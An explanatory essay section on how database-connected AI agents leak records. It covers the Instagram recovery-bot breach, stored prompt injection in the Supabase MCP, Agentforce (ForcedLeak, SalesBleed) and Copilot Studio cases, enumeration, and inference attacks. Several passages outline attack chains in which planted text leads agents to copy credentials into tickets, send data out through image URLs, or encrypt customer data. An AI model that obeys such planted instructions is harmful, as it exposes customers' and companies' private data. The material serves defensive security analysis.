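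Quarkslab did not consider the stricter instruction a security boundary because the tool had not changed. It still returned any patient's history to whoever got the model to call it, and attackers would try to get around each improved prompt. Quarkslab fixed the tool by adding a few lines of code that compare the requested number with the one in the login session. A shorter version takes the number directly from the session. With the fixed tool, the attack through the uploaded document failed even under the original, weaker prompt.

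The assistant ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, and the company reported single examples with no success rates. A current model might well ignore the hidden instruction. The demonstration is better evidence for the fix than for the attack, because the check doesn't involve the model and so works the same way with any model.

### The Instagram account recovery case

In 2026 a missing comparison of this kind let strangers take over Instagram accounts. Instagram's owner, Meta, had announced an AI support assistant in March that could "resolve account problems" (Tangermann, 2026, *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*). People locked out of their accounts could ask it for help getting back in.

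Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a failure in its account recovery tool, High Touch Support. The tool let a user ask for a password reset link by email. The system should have refused if the address the user gave didn't match the one on the account, but it sent the link to the new address. Whoever received the link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone.

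Press reports differ on one detail. Krebs on Security (2026), relying on a video that hackers released, reported that the assistant added the new address to the account and sent a one-time code to that address. In both versions, the asker chose the address, and no program checked that it belonged to the account's owner.

The breach began on April 17 and Meta discovered it on May 31, according to the company's filing in Maine, reported in Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. Hackers may have known of the flaw for longer. Tangermann cites Telegram messages, reviewed by the news site 404 Media, suggesting it had existed for several months.

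Instructions spread on Telegram on May 31. That weekend, intruders posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Meta said it disabled the tool the day it identified the attacks. On June 1 its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the company had fixed the problem. More users reported lost accounts on June 2, and people on Telegram claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. It is unclear whether it did, since some owners may have been late to notice an earlier theft.

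Meta gave Maine's attorney general a figure of 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta counted 37 people there and called that number an upper bound. It had counted users without two-factor authentication whose passwords were reset through the tool and whose accounts an unauthorized person had probably entered. Some of those people may have recovered their own accounts. SecurityWeek applied the same caution to the total, but this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* misreported the maximum as a minimum, "at least 20,225".

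An intruder could see the owner's email address or phone number, date of birth, posts, direct messages, activity history and linked accounts. Direct messages include what other people wrote, so a count of hijacked accounts leaves out others whose messages could be seen. Meta did not know what information, if any, the intruders had accessed.

Meta canceled the reset links that the faulty code had produced and made the affected users prove their identity again. It promised to fix the address check before bringing the tool back, and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

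### A tricked chatbot or a missing check

Many reporters said hackers had deceived the chatbot. This week in security wrote that they had "repeatedly tricked" it. Krebs on Security also used the word, and cited Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, who compared the attack to talking human support staff into giving access to someone's account. The headline of the first report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, suggested that asking was enough. Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path".

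*Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers*, from the security firm Malwarebytes, uses the older term "confused deputy" for the chatbot, which had permission to change accounts but no way to verify their owners. The term fits because the recovery system was authorized to reset the account's password, the stranger was not, and the system used its authority for the stranger. This is true whether or not anyone fooled the model, and whichever component lacked the check. Hardy's compiler also worked as its programmers intended, so Meta's statement could be entirely accurate and still describe a confused deputy.

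The attackers claimed accounts that were not theirs and disguised their location to match the owner's, but published reports contain no sign that they had to persuade the model to ignore its instructions. Willison (2026) thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection. The attackers used a recovery service for its advertised purpose but gave it an address that was not on the account. Goldin's comparison with human staff is partly fair, since a support worker who can send reset links anywhere could be fooled by the same lie. A company could protect both the worker and the chatbot with software that rejects any address not on the account.

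Meta's distinction between the tool and the separate code path deserves some skepticism. The assistant can start a password reset for any address an asker types, which is safe only if another program compares that address with the one on the account, so the two belong to one design. Meta placed the faulty check in Instagram's "recovery entry point" but did not say whether people could also reach it without the AI tool. If they could, the assistant was a convenient route to an ordinary web flaw; otherwise, connecting the assistant created the opening. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the only explanation from inside the company is a legal notice.

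The repair Meta promised is consistent with its diagnosis. Code would compare two email addresses, which would protect accounts even if the assistant accepted everything it read as true. If Meta had thought the model was too easily deceived, it would have trained it to scrutinize requests more closely.

The case is still weak evidence about agents that query databases. The attackers misused the assistant's permission to reset passwords, and did not ask it for records. Krebs on Security relayed a security blog's report that no back-end database had been breached. Once the attackers had working passwords, Instagram showed them the private messages as it would have shown the owner. Limiting each user to their own records would not have stopped this, because the attackers were logged in as the owner.

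## How can text stored in a database make an agent leak other records?

The hackers who took over Instagram accounts had to talk to the assistant themselves. An outsider can also get records without talking to the agent, by leaving text where the agent will later read it.

Suppose anyone can fill in the contact form on the clinic's website, and the clinic saves each message as a row in its database. Dana, a receptionist, is allowed to see every patient's record, and each morning she asks a staff version of the assistant to summarize the new messages. An outsider sends a message containing a question about opening hours, followed by an instruction meant for the assistant. The database correctly stores the message as text. Using a parameterized query wouldn't change this, because the outsider is targeting the assistant, not the database.

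In the morning the assistant fetches Dana's new messages. If the model mistakes the outsider's instruction for part of its task, it may make two more tool calls, one to fetch a list of patients and another to put the list where the outsider can see it. The service account allows both calls. Checking Dana's permissions would not stop the first call, because she is allowed to read the patients' records.

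Park calls this stored prompt injection in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, a 2025 article for the security company Trend Micro. The outsider needs no login and doesn't have to know who will ask the question or when. The text can sit in the table for weeks until the agent retrieves it to answer an employee's request.

### The lethal trifecta

Dana's assistant can leak records to a stranger only because it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry data away. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

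Removing any one of them would protect the patient list. If the assistant could read only the table of messages, the outsider could still mislead it but would get only other people's messages. If it read only text written by the clinic's staff, the outsider could not reach it. And if its words could appear only on Dana's screen, only she would see the list, which she is allowed to see.

Customers write much of what is in a company's database, but this untrusted content is easy to overlook because the company owns the database. Park cites feedback and delivery instructions as examples of fields that an outsider can fill in. A single table of orders can therefore contain both the private data and the planted text.

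The records can reach the outsider in several ways. The simplest is the agent's reply, if the agent answers emails or chats with the public. The agent can also copy the records into any field that it can write and the outsider can read, such as the comments on a support ticket. In that case the agent only updates a row, and the company's own website shows the row to the outsider, so the agent itself sends nothing over the internet.

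Links and images are harder to notice. A browser displays an image by requesting it from a web address, which can include extra text. If a model puts a customer's details in that address, whoever runs the server receives them when the image loads. A link normally needs a click, but some programs open links automatically to show a preview. Security researchers call attacks that don't require the victim to click "zero-click". Johann Rehberger demonstrated the image method against Microsoft's Bing agent in June 2023, according to Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with an email, used the same method two years later.

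### The Supabase demonstration

In 2025 a team at General Analysis demonstrated the whole sequence on a Supabase database. In their scenario, the database holds a company's customer support tickets and a table of secret credentials called `integration_tokens`.

Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes three parties who used the database with different rights. A customer could only create their own tickets and messages. A human support worker could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. A developer used the agent in Cursor, a code editor. The agent connected through Supabase's MCP server as `service_role`, an account that could run any SQL on any table.

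The developer asked the agent for the latest support tickets. One contained instructions the customer had planted. The agent followed them, reading every row of `integration_tokens` and writing the contents into the ticket as a new message. The customer could then see the company's credentials by refreshing the page.

Row-level security was on, but Supabase exempts `service_role` from it by design. Willison quotes General Analysis on this in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. The title comes from General Analysis and describes what the account could reach, but the demonstration leaked only one table of test data.

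Pomerium, which sells access-control gateways, concludes that row-level security can't protect data from a confused agent with too many privileges. That is true of an agent whose account is exempt from the row-level rules. If the same agent had connected as the support worker, it couldn't have read the credentials table, and the planted text could have exposed other tickets at most.

Limiting the agent to the asker's rights would not have prevented the leak, because the asker was a developer who was entitled to see the credentials. The agent needed to have fewer rights than the developer. Reading tickets does not require access to credentials, but a developer's agent also handles other jobs that might, and this one used the same connection for all of them.

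### Supabase's reply

In its September 2025 response, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, Supabase accepted that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards risks a leak, but added that no customer had reported losing data through MCP. It also objected that MCP does not "bypass" row-level security, which stays fully enforced, although a server may run with higher privileges, as it did here.

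This last objection is mostly about wording. The database applied its rules correctly, since they exempt the account, just as Tymshare's operating system correctly gave the compiler the access its license allowed.

Supabase was more candid about its own defenses. It had wrapped query results in a warning telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and had tested the warning on weaker models, which are easier to mislead. It had also tried using a model to detect dangerous content. These measures lowered the risk but didn't eliminate it, and the company concluded that "guardrails alone aren't enough". Its main advice was to connect agents to test databases or anonymized copies instead of production data, the live records of real customers.

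That advice would work, but many people won't follow it because, as the same post explains, those who build software alone with AI tools often have no separate test database and develop directly on the live one. Supabase had first disputed the demonstration's set-up before recognizing this.

The post also restates Willison's trifecta in a less useful form. Its "technical" version lists a model that understands instructions, tools the model can call, and access to private data. Every database agent has all three. Willison's version helps a developer identify which agents are at risk, because some agents never read a stranger's text or have no way to send data out.

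In its 2026 documentation, Supabase warns developers about a support-ticket attack very like the one General Analysis staged. Supabase still wraps query results in a notice to the model, which it calls "not foolproof". It tells developers not to offer the server to their own customers, because the server acts with the developer's permissions. In September 2025, Supabase was planning access tokens with narrower permissions, but developers who register an application by hand still have to grant the application every permission, including write access.

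Read-only mode is the most relevant safeguard for this attack. Willison points out that it prevents the agent from leaking the stolen data by writing it into a ticket. But Supabase relies on the developer to add the setting to the connection address, and a server without a project setting can reach all of an organization's projects.

Supabase nevertheless calls prompt injection the number one concern even in read-only mode. This fits Willison's view if the agent has other tools. He notes that most attacks of this kind on MCP depend on users combining several servers, and that the Supabase server was unusual in supplying all three parts of the trifecta by itself. A developer who switches it to read-only and then connects an email server gives the agent another way to send records out.

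Supabase also advises developers to approve each tool call by hand, but warns that people tire of approving calls and that part of a call may be off the screen when they approve it.

### Trend Micro's tests

Park's 2025 research used Pandora, an agent Trend Micro built for the research, with a sample database called Chinook. Stored text enters at the last step, when a model summarizes the rows the database has returned. By then, the question and the query have passed every check.

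In one scenario, a customer service worker asks for a customer's purchase record. Text planted in the record causes the model to write and send a phishing email to the company's staff instead of summarizing the record. Phishing emails impersonate someone trustworthy to get people to reveal passwords or open harmful links. No records leak directly, but the email comes from inside the company, and a password stolen this way might give an outsider more access than the agent could.

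A second scenario uses a vector store, which finds records by meaning. Software converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Park describes a system that saves results under their titles and reuses them when someone asks for a similar title. An outsider who submits an entry under a suitable title can make it appear in many people's searches. In the clinic, Dana's colleagues might then retrieve the planted message by asking an ordinary question on the same subject, without asking for new messages.

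Park also tested whether a logged-in user could get employee records by lying. A direct request failed, but the user obtained the records by repeating a false claim about whose data they were. The article gives single examples and no success rates, so it is weak evidence of how often these attacks would work.

Trend Micro returned to the subject in May 2026. *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* (Park, 2026) introduces the term "return-to-tool" for planted text that gets an agent to use its approved tools against the person it serves. The name refers to return-oriented programming, an older technique in which an attacker strings together pieces of code that a program already contains. *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, from the company's research arm, TrendAI, reports working attacks on a database server meant to be read-only, an agent that sorts support tickets, and a system that reads customers' passports.

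The first setting matters for the advice to use read-only mode. A package for connecting agents to PostgreSQL, a widely used database, was supposed to give them read-only access, but a flaw that had been public for more than a year let queries get around the restriction. Park writes that users downloaded the package over 100,000 times from Docker Hub, a site for sharing ready-to-run software, and that it disappeared from the site soon after Trend Micro reported the problem in January 2026. Park infers "countless production deployments" from the downloads, but one developer or automated test can download a package many times. The flaw is not evidence against Supabase's read-only mode, which runs queries as a database user without write permission.

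In the ticket-sorting test, the planted text led the agent to encrypt every email address in the customer table with a key that only the attacker held. No data was stolen, but the test shows that an agent with write permission can do serious damage even if a company has blocked every way to send data out.

The passport test is closest to a leak of records. Banks and other companies must check who their customers are, and some use an agent to copy the details from a photographed passport into a database. Hidden text in one image led the agent to disclose other customers' records. Park tried the attack on 13 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and describes it as reproduced across all 13. In a chart caption, however, Park claims only full or partial success against "nearly every vendor". Even partial success against most vendors' models is serious, but a company choosing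 a model would want to know which ones resisted and how often.

Park argues that frequent refusals wouldn't be enough, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model refuses nine times out of ten and each attempt is independent, an attacker who submits ten tickets has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Repeated attempts on one model are probably not independent, since a model that refuses a text once is likely to refuse it again. But an attacker can change the wording, and submitting a ticket takes almost no effort.

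TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* concludes that the controls most companies have do not stop these attacks. A web firewall looks for malicious code, but these attacks are written in ordinary sentences. Isolating the agent in a container doesn't help when the attack uses only tools inside the container. Park adds that role-based access control (RBAC) does not limit which rows an agent may read, but does not mention row-level security. Trend Micro sells security products, and its claim that "your AI agent is already compromised" goes well beyond its evidence, which consists of its own tests.

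### Agentforce and Copilot Studio

The same pattern has come up repeatedly in Agentforce and Copilot Studio, two products that many companies buy ready-made. Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for agents that work with the contacts, sales and deals companies keep in its customer relationship management (CRM) software. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents.

| Disclosure | Entry point | Data in reach | Vendor's fix |
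|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio test, July 2025 | Email to the agent | Customer records in a connected CRM | Apparently a filter for malicious text |
| ForcedLeak in Agentforce, September 2025 | Public sales inquiry form | Contacts, sales plans, internal messages | A list of permitted web addresses |
| Capsule's findings in both products, April 2026 | SharePoint forms and public sales inquiry forms | Sensitive company data | Patches, with few details |
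| SalesBleed in Agentforce, September 2026 | Public sales inquiry form | Accounts, contacts, deal sizes | A repair to the control on web addresses |

*A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes the first of these tests. Zenity copied a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio and that Microsoft had presented on YouTube. Any incoming email triggered the copy, no matter who sent it. Zenity first got it to reveal the names of its data sources and tools. Another email got it to look up customer records in a connected Salesforce database and send them to the attacker, dozens in one message. No employee took part, so the person who planted the text was also the asker.

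Microsoft rated the problem critical and paid Zenity $8,000. It issued a fix in April 2025, two months after the report, but did not explain it. Zenity's tests suggested that a classifier now recognized the malicious emails and kept them from the agent. Sharbat expected emails worded differently to get through, and compared the fix to adding one more sample to a list of known malware.

Noma Security discovered ForcedLeak, a vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce that an attacker could exploit through an employee's ordinary request. Salesforce's customers can put a Web-to-Lead form on their websites. The form saves each visitor's inquiry as a "lead", a possible sale. An attacker could plant instructions in the form's description field, which ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) identifies as the entry point. When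 an employee later asked the agent about the lead, the agent followed the planted instructions. In the example discussed in Willison's *ForcedLeak* (2025), the agent collected the email addresses of other leads and sent them out through an image.

Salesforce already had a defense against this, a list of domains from which its pages could load content. But the registration for one listed domain had expired, and anyone could buy it for $5, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce had begun enforcing "Trusted URLs", a list of web addresses to which its agents may send output, by September 8, and it also took back control of the expired domain. Itay Ravia of Aim Labs, which had found EchoLeak, told the outlet that ForcedLeak was a variant of that attack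 made for Salesforce.

In April 2026 Capsule Security disclosed two more flaws, ShareLeak in Microsoft's Copilot and PipeLeak in Salesforce's Agentforce. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that attackers could exploit ShareLeak through forms in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, and PipeLeak through public sales inquiry forms.

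Microsoft listed ShareLeak in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities with a severity of 7.5 out of 10, according to Aviatrix, a network security company. Capsule called the listing "highly unusual" for a prompt injection flaw in a platform for building agents, the news site Claw Times reported. A listing lets security teams track a flaw like any other, but it may also lead people to think that installing a patch fully fixes the problem. Capsule said Salesforce had not published an advisory on PipeLeak when the findings came out.

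SalesBleed, a flaw that Zenity reported to Salesforce in June 2026 and published on September 24, also let outsiders plant text through Salesforce's inquiry form. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, explains that an agent would read the planted inquiry during normal work, query other records and send the results out by a route that evaded Trusted URLs. Zenity's demonstration collected company names and deal sizes, but an attacker could have used the planted text to request anything the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, reported that the flaw also let an outsider make the agent post phishing messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. Salesforce completed its fix on August 18.

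None of these disclosures names a company that lost data to a real attacker. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, states that the flaws Capsule disclosed were exploited "in practice" by attackers. But the entry identifies no victim, and the OECD labels its text as AI-generated. It most likely describes the researchers' demonstration as if it were a theft.

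The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because the agent in such an attack uses its own login and usual tools, and Park notes that the audit log would show routine operations. A company might find the theft only by comparing what the agent did with what its employee had asked for.

### Exits and causes

Salesforce fixed both ForcedLeak and SalesBleed by limiting where an agent's output could go. It introduced the limit in 2025 and repaired it after Zenity found a way around it less than a year later. Strangers could still write in the form, and the agent still read what they wrote. Neither fix, as reported, changed which records the agent could query while reading that text.

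Blocking the routes by which an agent can send data out is reasonable. If Willison is right that a theft needs all three parts of the trifecta, an agent with no such route cannot leak records to a stranger, even if the stranger misleads it. But the company has to find every route, including any that depend on the renewal of a domain name. Blocking them also doesn't address the phishing messages in Slack or the encrypted email addresses in Trend Micro's test.

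Microsoft's apparent fix of April 2025 instead filtered what the agent read. It stopped the emails that Zenity had sent, but a year later Capsule got instructions into a Copilot Studio agent through a form. The company's other assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, has had a similar history since EchoLeak. On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three new zero-click attack chains that use emails to steal data.

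SalesBleed had two causes. The first was the model's inability to keep instructions and data apart. No one yet knows how to fix this, and the NCSC thinks it may never be possible. The second was an ordinary permissions problem that a vendor could have fixed. An agent reading one inquiry from a stranger could query the whole company's accounts and contacts.

A vendor or its customer can change that without improving the model, for example by letting the agent open only the inquiry while summarizing it. The salesperson would then lose a common use of the agent, which is checking whether the company already does business with the sender. To check this, the agent has to read the stranger's text and search the customer records in the same task.

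## How can many permitted answers reveal protected records?

In the leaks described so far, a single answer or message gave someone records they had no right to see. An asker can also collect protected information over many requests. Sometimes the system wrongly returns one record per request, and the asker keeps changing the record number until they have thousands. In other cases the asker is entitled to every answer and learns the protected fact only by comparing them. Both problems are older than language models. Checking each request against the asker's permissions solves the first but does little about the second, because no single request breaks a rule.

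### Going through the numbers

Enumeration means collecting records by trying possible identifiers or questions one after another. Ana got Ben's test result by swapping two digits of her patient number. If she realized that any patient's number would work, she could start at 1 and keep going. If the clinic numbers its patients in order, almost every number she tried would match a patient.

The underlying flaw is insecure direct object reference, the same flaw that let Ana see Ben's result. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security flaws, calls it broken object level authorization. Its *API1:2023 Broken Object Level Authorization* explains that servers usually don't fully track what a user is doing, and rely on the identifier in each request to decide what to fetch. It rates the flaw as widespread and easy to exploit.

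This kind of flaw has caused large breaches. CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a 2023 advisory written with the NSA and Australia's cyber security center, lists a 2012 case in which someone obtained the personal data of more than 100,000 mobile device owners. In 2019 the same kind of flaw exposed more than 800 million financial files at a US company. The agencies warn that attackers can automate the requests and developers can't install a standard component to fix the problem, because each application has its own rules about who may see what.

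### The McHire case

In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found this flaw behind a hiring chatbot. McHire is a recruitment platform that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. Applicants chat with a bot named Olivia, made by the company Paradox.ai, which collects their contact details and preferred shifts and gives them a personality test. Carroll and Curry published their account on Carroll's website as *Would you like an IDOR with that?*

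They tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed, apparently because the bot could only give prepared replies. Then they noticed a login link for Paradox staff. It accepted 123456 as both the username and the password, and they became administrators of a test restaurant.

They applied for one of a restaurant's test jobs to see what the restaurant sees. The restaurant's page fetched their application through an internal API, an interface that lets programs request data from each other. The request identified the application by a number slightly above 64 million. When they tried a lower number, the API returned another applicant's name and contact details, along with a token for logging in as that applicant.

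Carroll and Curry reported the problem on June 30. The password stopped working within two hours, and Paradox confirmed the next evening that it had fixed everything.

Carroll and Curry wrote that the flaws gave access to the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. They seem to have based this on the number attached to their own application, since they did not download the records to count them. Paradox objected in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that the records were chat interactions, most of which were not linked to a candidate and contained no personal data. If so, about 64 million records were accessible, but fewer people were exposed. Paradox did not say how many.

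The researchers downloaded seven records, the only ones anyone is known to have viewed, and five of them contained a candidate's details. McDonald's said the effect was limited because the researchers had viewed only five records, Communications of the ACM reported. Paradox said that nobody else had used the test account, whose last login had been in 2019. But Carroll and Curry wrote that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have fetched the same records. Someone with an ordinary restaurant account may therefore have done so earlier, even if Paradox is right about the test account.

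The flaw was in the service behind the chatbot, so a better model would not have prevented it. The only attack the researchers tried on Olivia, the chatbot, failed, possibly because Olivia could do so little. An agent that could call the same API with any number an applicant gave it would have been a second way to reach the records, without an administrator's password.

### Two totals and a subtraction

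Suppose a company lets managers ask its assistant for salary totals but not for any one person's salary. A manager asks for the total for a team of ten and gets 520,000, then asks for the total without one colleague and gets 468,000. The difference, 52,000, is that colleague's salary.

Both answers were totals for groups, so both were permitted. The manager could also have learned the same thing unintentionally, by asking for the team's total in May and again in June, if one person had left in between and nothing else had changed.

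Denning and Denning, in *Data Security*, distinguish access controls, which determine what data a user may read, from inference controls, which keep people from working out confidential facts by combining statistics. Row-level security and per-call authorization are both access controls. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, concluded that such controls were the wrong tool for this problem, partly because they keep no history of the information a system has already given out. The manager's second question is harmless if the manager has not asked the first. (The same gap exists in tests of language models: Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, leave out inference, such as working out a forbidden salary from a permitted hourly wage and hours worked.)

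### Why minimum group sizes fail

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) showed in *The Tracker* that individual records are almost never safe even if the system refuses questions about both small groups and nearly everyone. Questions about nearly everyone must be refused because an asker could subtract the answer from the total for the whole company to get the answer for the small group left out.

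In one example, an invented college has twelve people, and its database rejects any query about fewer than two people or more than ten. Dodd is the only female professor of computer science, so the database rejects a query for the total salary of female computer science professors. It allows a query for the total salary of all seven men, which is $104,000, and another for everyone who is either a man or a female computer science professor, which is $119,000. The second group is the seven men plus Dodd, so the difference of $15,000 is her salary.

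The men are only there to make the group large enough. Denning and colleagues call a group that can serve this purpose for any question a general tracker. Let C be the group the asker wants to know about, T the tracker, and q(X) the total for group X. If C is too small for the database to answer directly, then

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(everyone).

Each person in C belongs to both of the first two groups, and everyone else belongs to exactly one, so adding the two groups' totals and subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for C. The asker gets the total for everyone by adding q(T) and q(not T). A similar formula covers groups that are too large. The asker never needs more than six questions, and the same tracker works for every person in the database.

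If the smallest permitted group has k people and the database has n, any group with between 2k and n − 2k people is a general tracker. One always exists if n is at least 4k and the database contains at least 2k + 1 distinguishable kinds of people. Real records are usually varied enough. Jan Schlörer, whose earlier work the paper extends, had found that ten characteristics could distinguish 98% of the records in a medical database. Finding a tracker also looked easy, since Schlörer calculated that often more than 99% of possible groups would be trackers if all characteristics were equally common, although nobody had definitively studied real databases.

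To rule out general trackers by raising the minimum, a company with 1,000 employees would have to refuse every question about fewer than 251 people or more than 749. A method that uses two trackers can still work until the minimum exceeds a third of the workforce. Denning and colleagues concluded that limits this strict would ruin the database's usefulness for statistics without securing it.

The proof assumes that the database gives exact answers and lets people combine conditions freely with "and", "or" and "not". Text-to-SQL offers the same freedom to people who can't write a query, while a set of fixed tools can remove it. Denning and colleagues mention the option of dividing the records into blocks in advance and reporting only on whole blocks, so that no combination of questions can isolate anything smaller than a block. An assistant whose only salary tool returns totals for whole departments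 would come close to this, as long as no department is very small and staff changes don't reveal anyone's salary. A manager couldn't use it to compare the salaries of people hired before and after a certain date.

### Too many accurate answers

The system could also add a small random error to every answer. If each salary total were off by a different random amount, say a few thousand, subtracting one from the other would give only a rough idea of the colleague's pay.

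In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that adding small errors to answers does not protect records if the system answers many questions. Their model of a database has one secret bit per person, such as whether a patient has a certain diagnosis. An asker picks a group and learns approximately how many of its members have the diagnosis. If the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of people in the database, the asker can recover nearly everyone's bit with a feasible number of questions about random groups and an ordinary amount of computing.

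For a clinic with 10,000 patients, the square root is 100. That figure gives a sense of scale rather than an exact threshold for this clinic, because the theorem describes what happens as databases grow. Counts that are wrong by only two or three patients would offer little protection against someone who could ask enough questions.

The main practical obstacle is the number of questions. The asker needs at least about as many questions as there are patients, and must know who is in each group. A person typing into a chat window would give up long before asking that many, but a program sending questions through the same assistant might not. No single question would have to look suspicious in its wording or subject.

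### What the queries reveal about the database

Askers can also piece together a database's schema, which consists of the names of its tables and columns and the type of data in each. In *Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities*, Klisura and Rios (2024) tested how much of the schema someone with no access to the database could reconstruct from the SQL that text-to-SQL models write. Tools for analysts often show this SQL so that users can check it.

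The researchers first sent each model a batch of meaningless strings and questions about the database's structure. GPT-4 guessed the schema from the model's output, wrote 30 follow-up questions to fill in the gaps, and then reconstructed the schema from everything the model had produced. The researchers compared this method with a single direct request for the schema, then repeated both tests with a protective prompt instructing the model to refuse nonsense and questions about the structure.

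The table gives their F1 scores for recovering table names on Spider, a public collection of 200 databases. F1 combines the share of guessed names that were correct with the share of real names that the attack found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model that wrote the SQL | One direct request | Many inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.474 | 0.973 |
| GPT-4 with protective prompt | 0.035 | 0.772 |
| Llama 2 | 0.532 | 0.978 |
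| Llama 2 with protective prompt | 0.227 | 0.904 |
| Llama 3 | 0.401 | 0.852 |
| Llama 3 with protective prompt | 0.293 | 0.796 |

The protective prompt nearly eliminated the leak from GPT-4 when the asker made one obvious request. It did much less when the asker sent many inputs, because most of the follow-up questions were ordinary questions about the data. To answer a question about which courses students take, for example, a model must write a query that names the student and course tables. A developer who tested the prompt only with the direct request would have greatly overestimated how well it worked.

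Asking more questions also revealed more about which columns belong to which tables. On BIRD, a collection of larger and more realistic databases, GPT-4's score for matching columns to the right tables rose from 0.352 with 50 initial inputs to 0.458 with 100 and 0.601 with 300.

These leaks exposed names, not records. That can still matter, since a table name may reveal an unannounced project, and knowing the structure helps an attacker plan what to do next. But the databases averaged only five to seven tables, while a large company's may have hundreds or thousands, and the models are now old. The experiment also doesn't apply directly to an assistant like Ana's, which shows the answer but hides the SQL.

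Klisura and Rios recommend giving the model only the parts of the schema that the asker is allowed to know about. This seems much better than a protective prompt because a model can't reveal a table name it never received, however many questions someone asks. It might still guess one, though. Developers must also build a separate prompt for each role and update it when permissions change.

### Defenses against enumeration

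A check that the asker may see the requested record ends enumeration. Once it is in place, Ana can try every patient number and still get only her own results. CISA and its partners recommend such a check on every request that reads, changes or deletes sensitive data, with refusal as the default. The difficulty is making sure no request escapes it. Paradox admitted that none of its penetration tests, in which hired experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, had identified the faulty API. (The database itself can enforce ownership, which leaves fewer places where a developer can forget the check.)

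Unguessable identifiers make enumeration harder even if the system doesn't check permissions. If the clinic replaced 1024 with a long random string, Ana could no longer find other patients by counting. CISA recommends this in its advisory but warns developers not to treat the identifiers as a security control. An identifier can appear in a shared link, an email or a log, and Auth0, a company that sells login software, points out that an attacker who discovers it gets past the protection. The protection is weaker still when an assistant can search for patients by name, because the assistant will find the random string and the asker never needs to guess it.

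The wording of refusals can leak information too. If the assistant replies "no such patient" to one number and "you may not see this patient" to another, Ana learns which numbers are real. If she can search by name, she learns who is a patient, and at an addiction or HIV clinic that alone may be private. A uniform refusal gives the same reply in both cases. This slightly inconveniences honest users, because a nurse who mistypes a number can't tell whether she made a mistake or lacks permission.

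With an agent, the tool has to make the two replies identical before the model sees them, because a model that receives the real reason may include it in its answer to be helpful. The clinic's internal logs should still record the real reason, because CISA and its partners advise operators to watch for tampering and note that web servers' "forbidden" and "not found" errors are associated with enumeration.

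Rate limits cap how much an asker can request in a given time. Going through 64 million numbers would take about two years at one record per second, or 175 years at 1,000 records a day. The daily limit would keep a mass breach small, unless the attacker has many accounts. But it wouldn't protect the first thousand people, and someone who wants one particular record needs only one request.

For an agent, a limit on the number of records returned is also more useful than a limit on messages. If the agent can write any SQL query, one chat message can return every row in a table, so a limit of 20 messages an hour would offer little protection. Even a limit on records would not have stopped the manager, who needed two totals and no individual records.

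### Defenses against inference

Query auditing addresses the manager's subtraction. The system keeps a history of what it has told each asker and refuses a question if the answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal a protected fact. It would give the total for ten people and then refuse the total for nine of them.

The history has to include everything the asker knows, and the system can't see all of that. Two managers could each ask one of the questions and share the answers. A manager might already know the total for ten people from a budget document. The company could keep one history for everybody, but then an ordinary question from one department could prevent another from getting an answer it needs.

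A refusal can also reveal the fact it was supposed to protect. Suppose someone learns that the highest salary among three employees is 60,000, then asks for the highest among two of them. If that figure is lower, the third employee must earn 60,000, so the auditor refuses. If it is also 60,000, the third employee's salary remains unknown and the auditor answers. The asker can therefore infer from a refusal that the third employee earns 60,000. To avoid this, the auditor must decide without using the true answer, which means refusing some questions that would have been harmless to answer.

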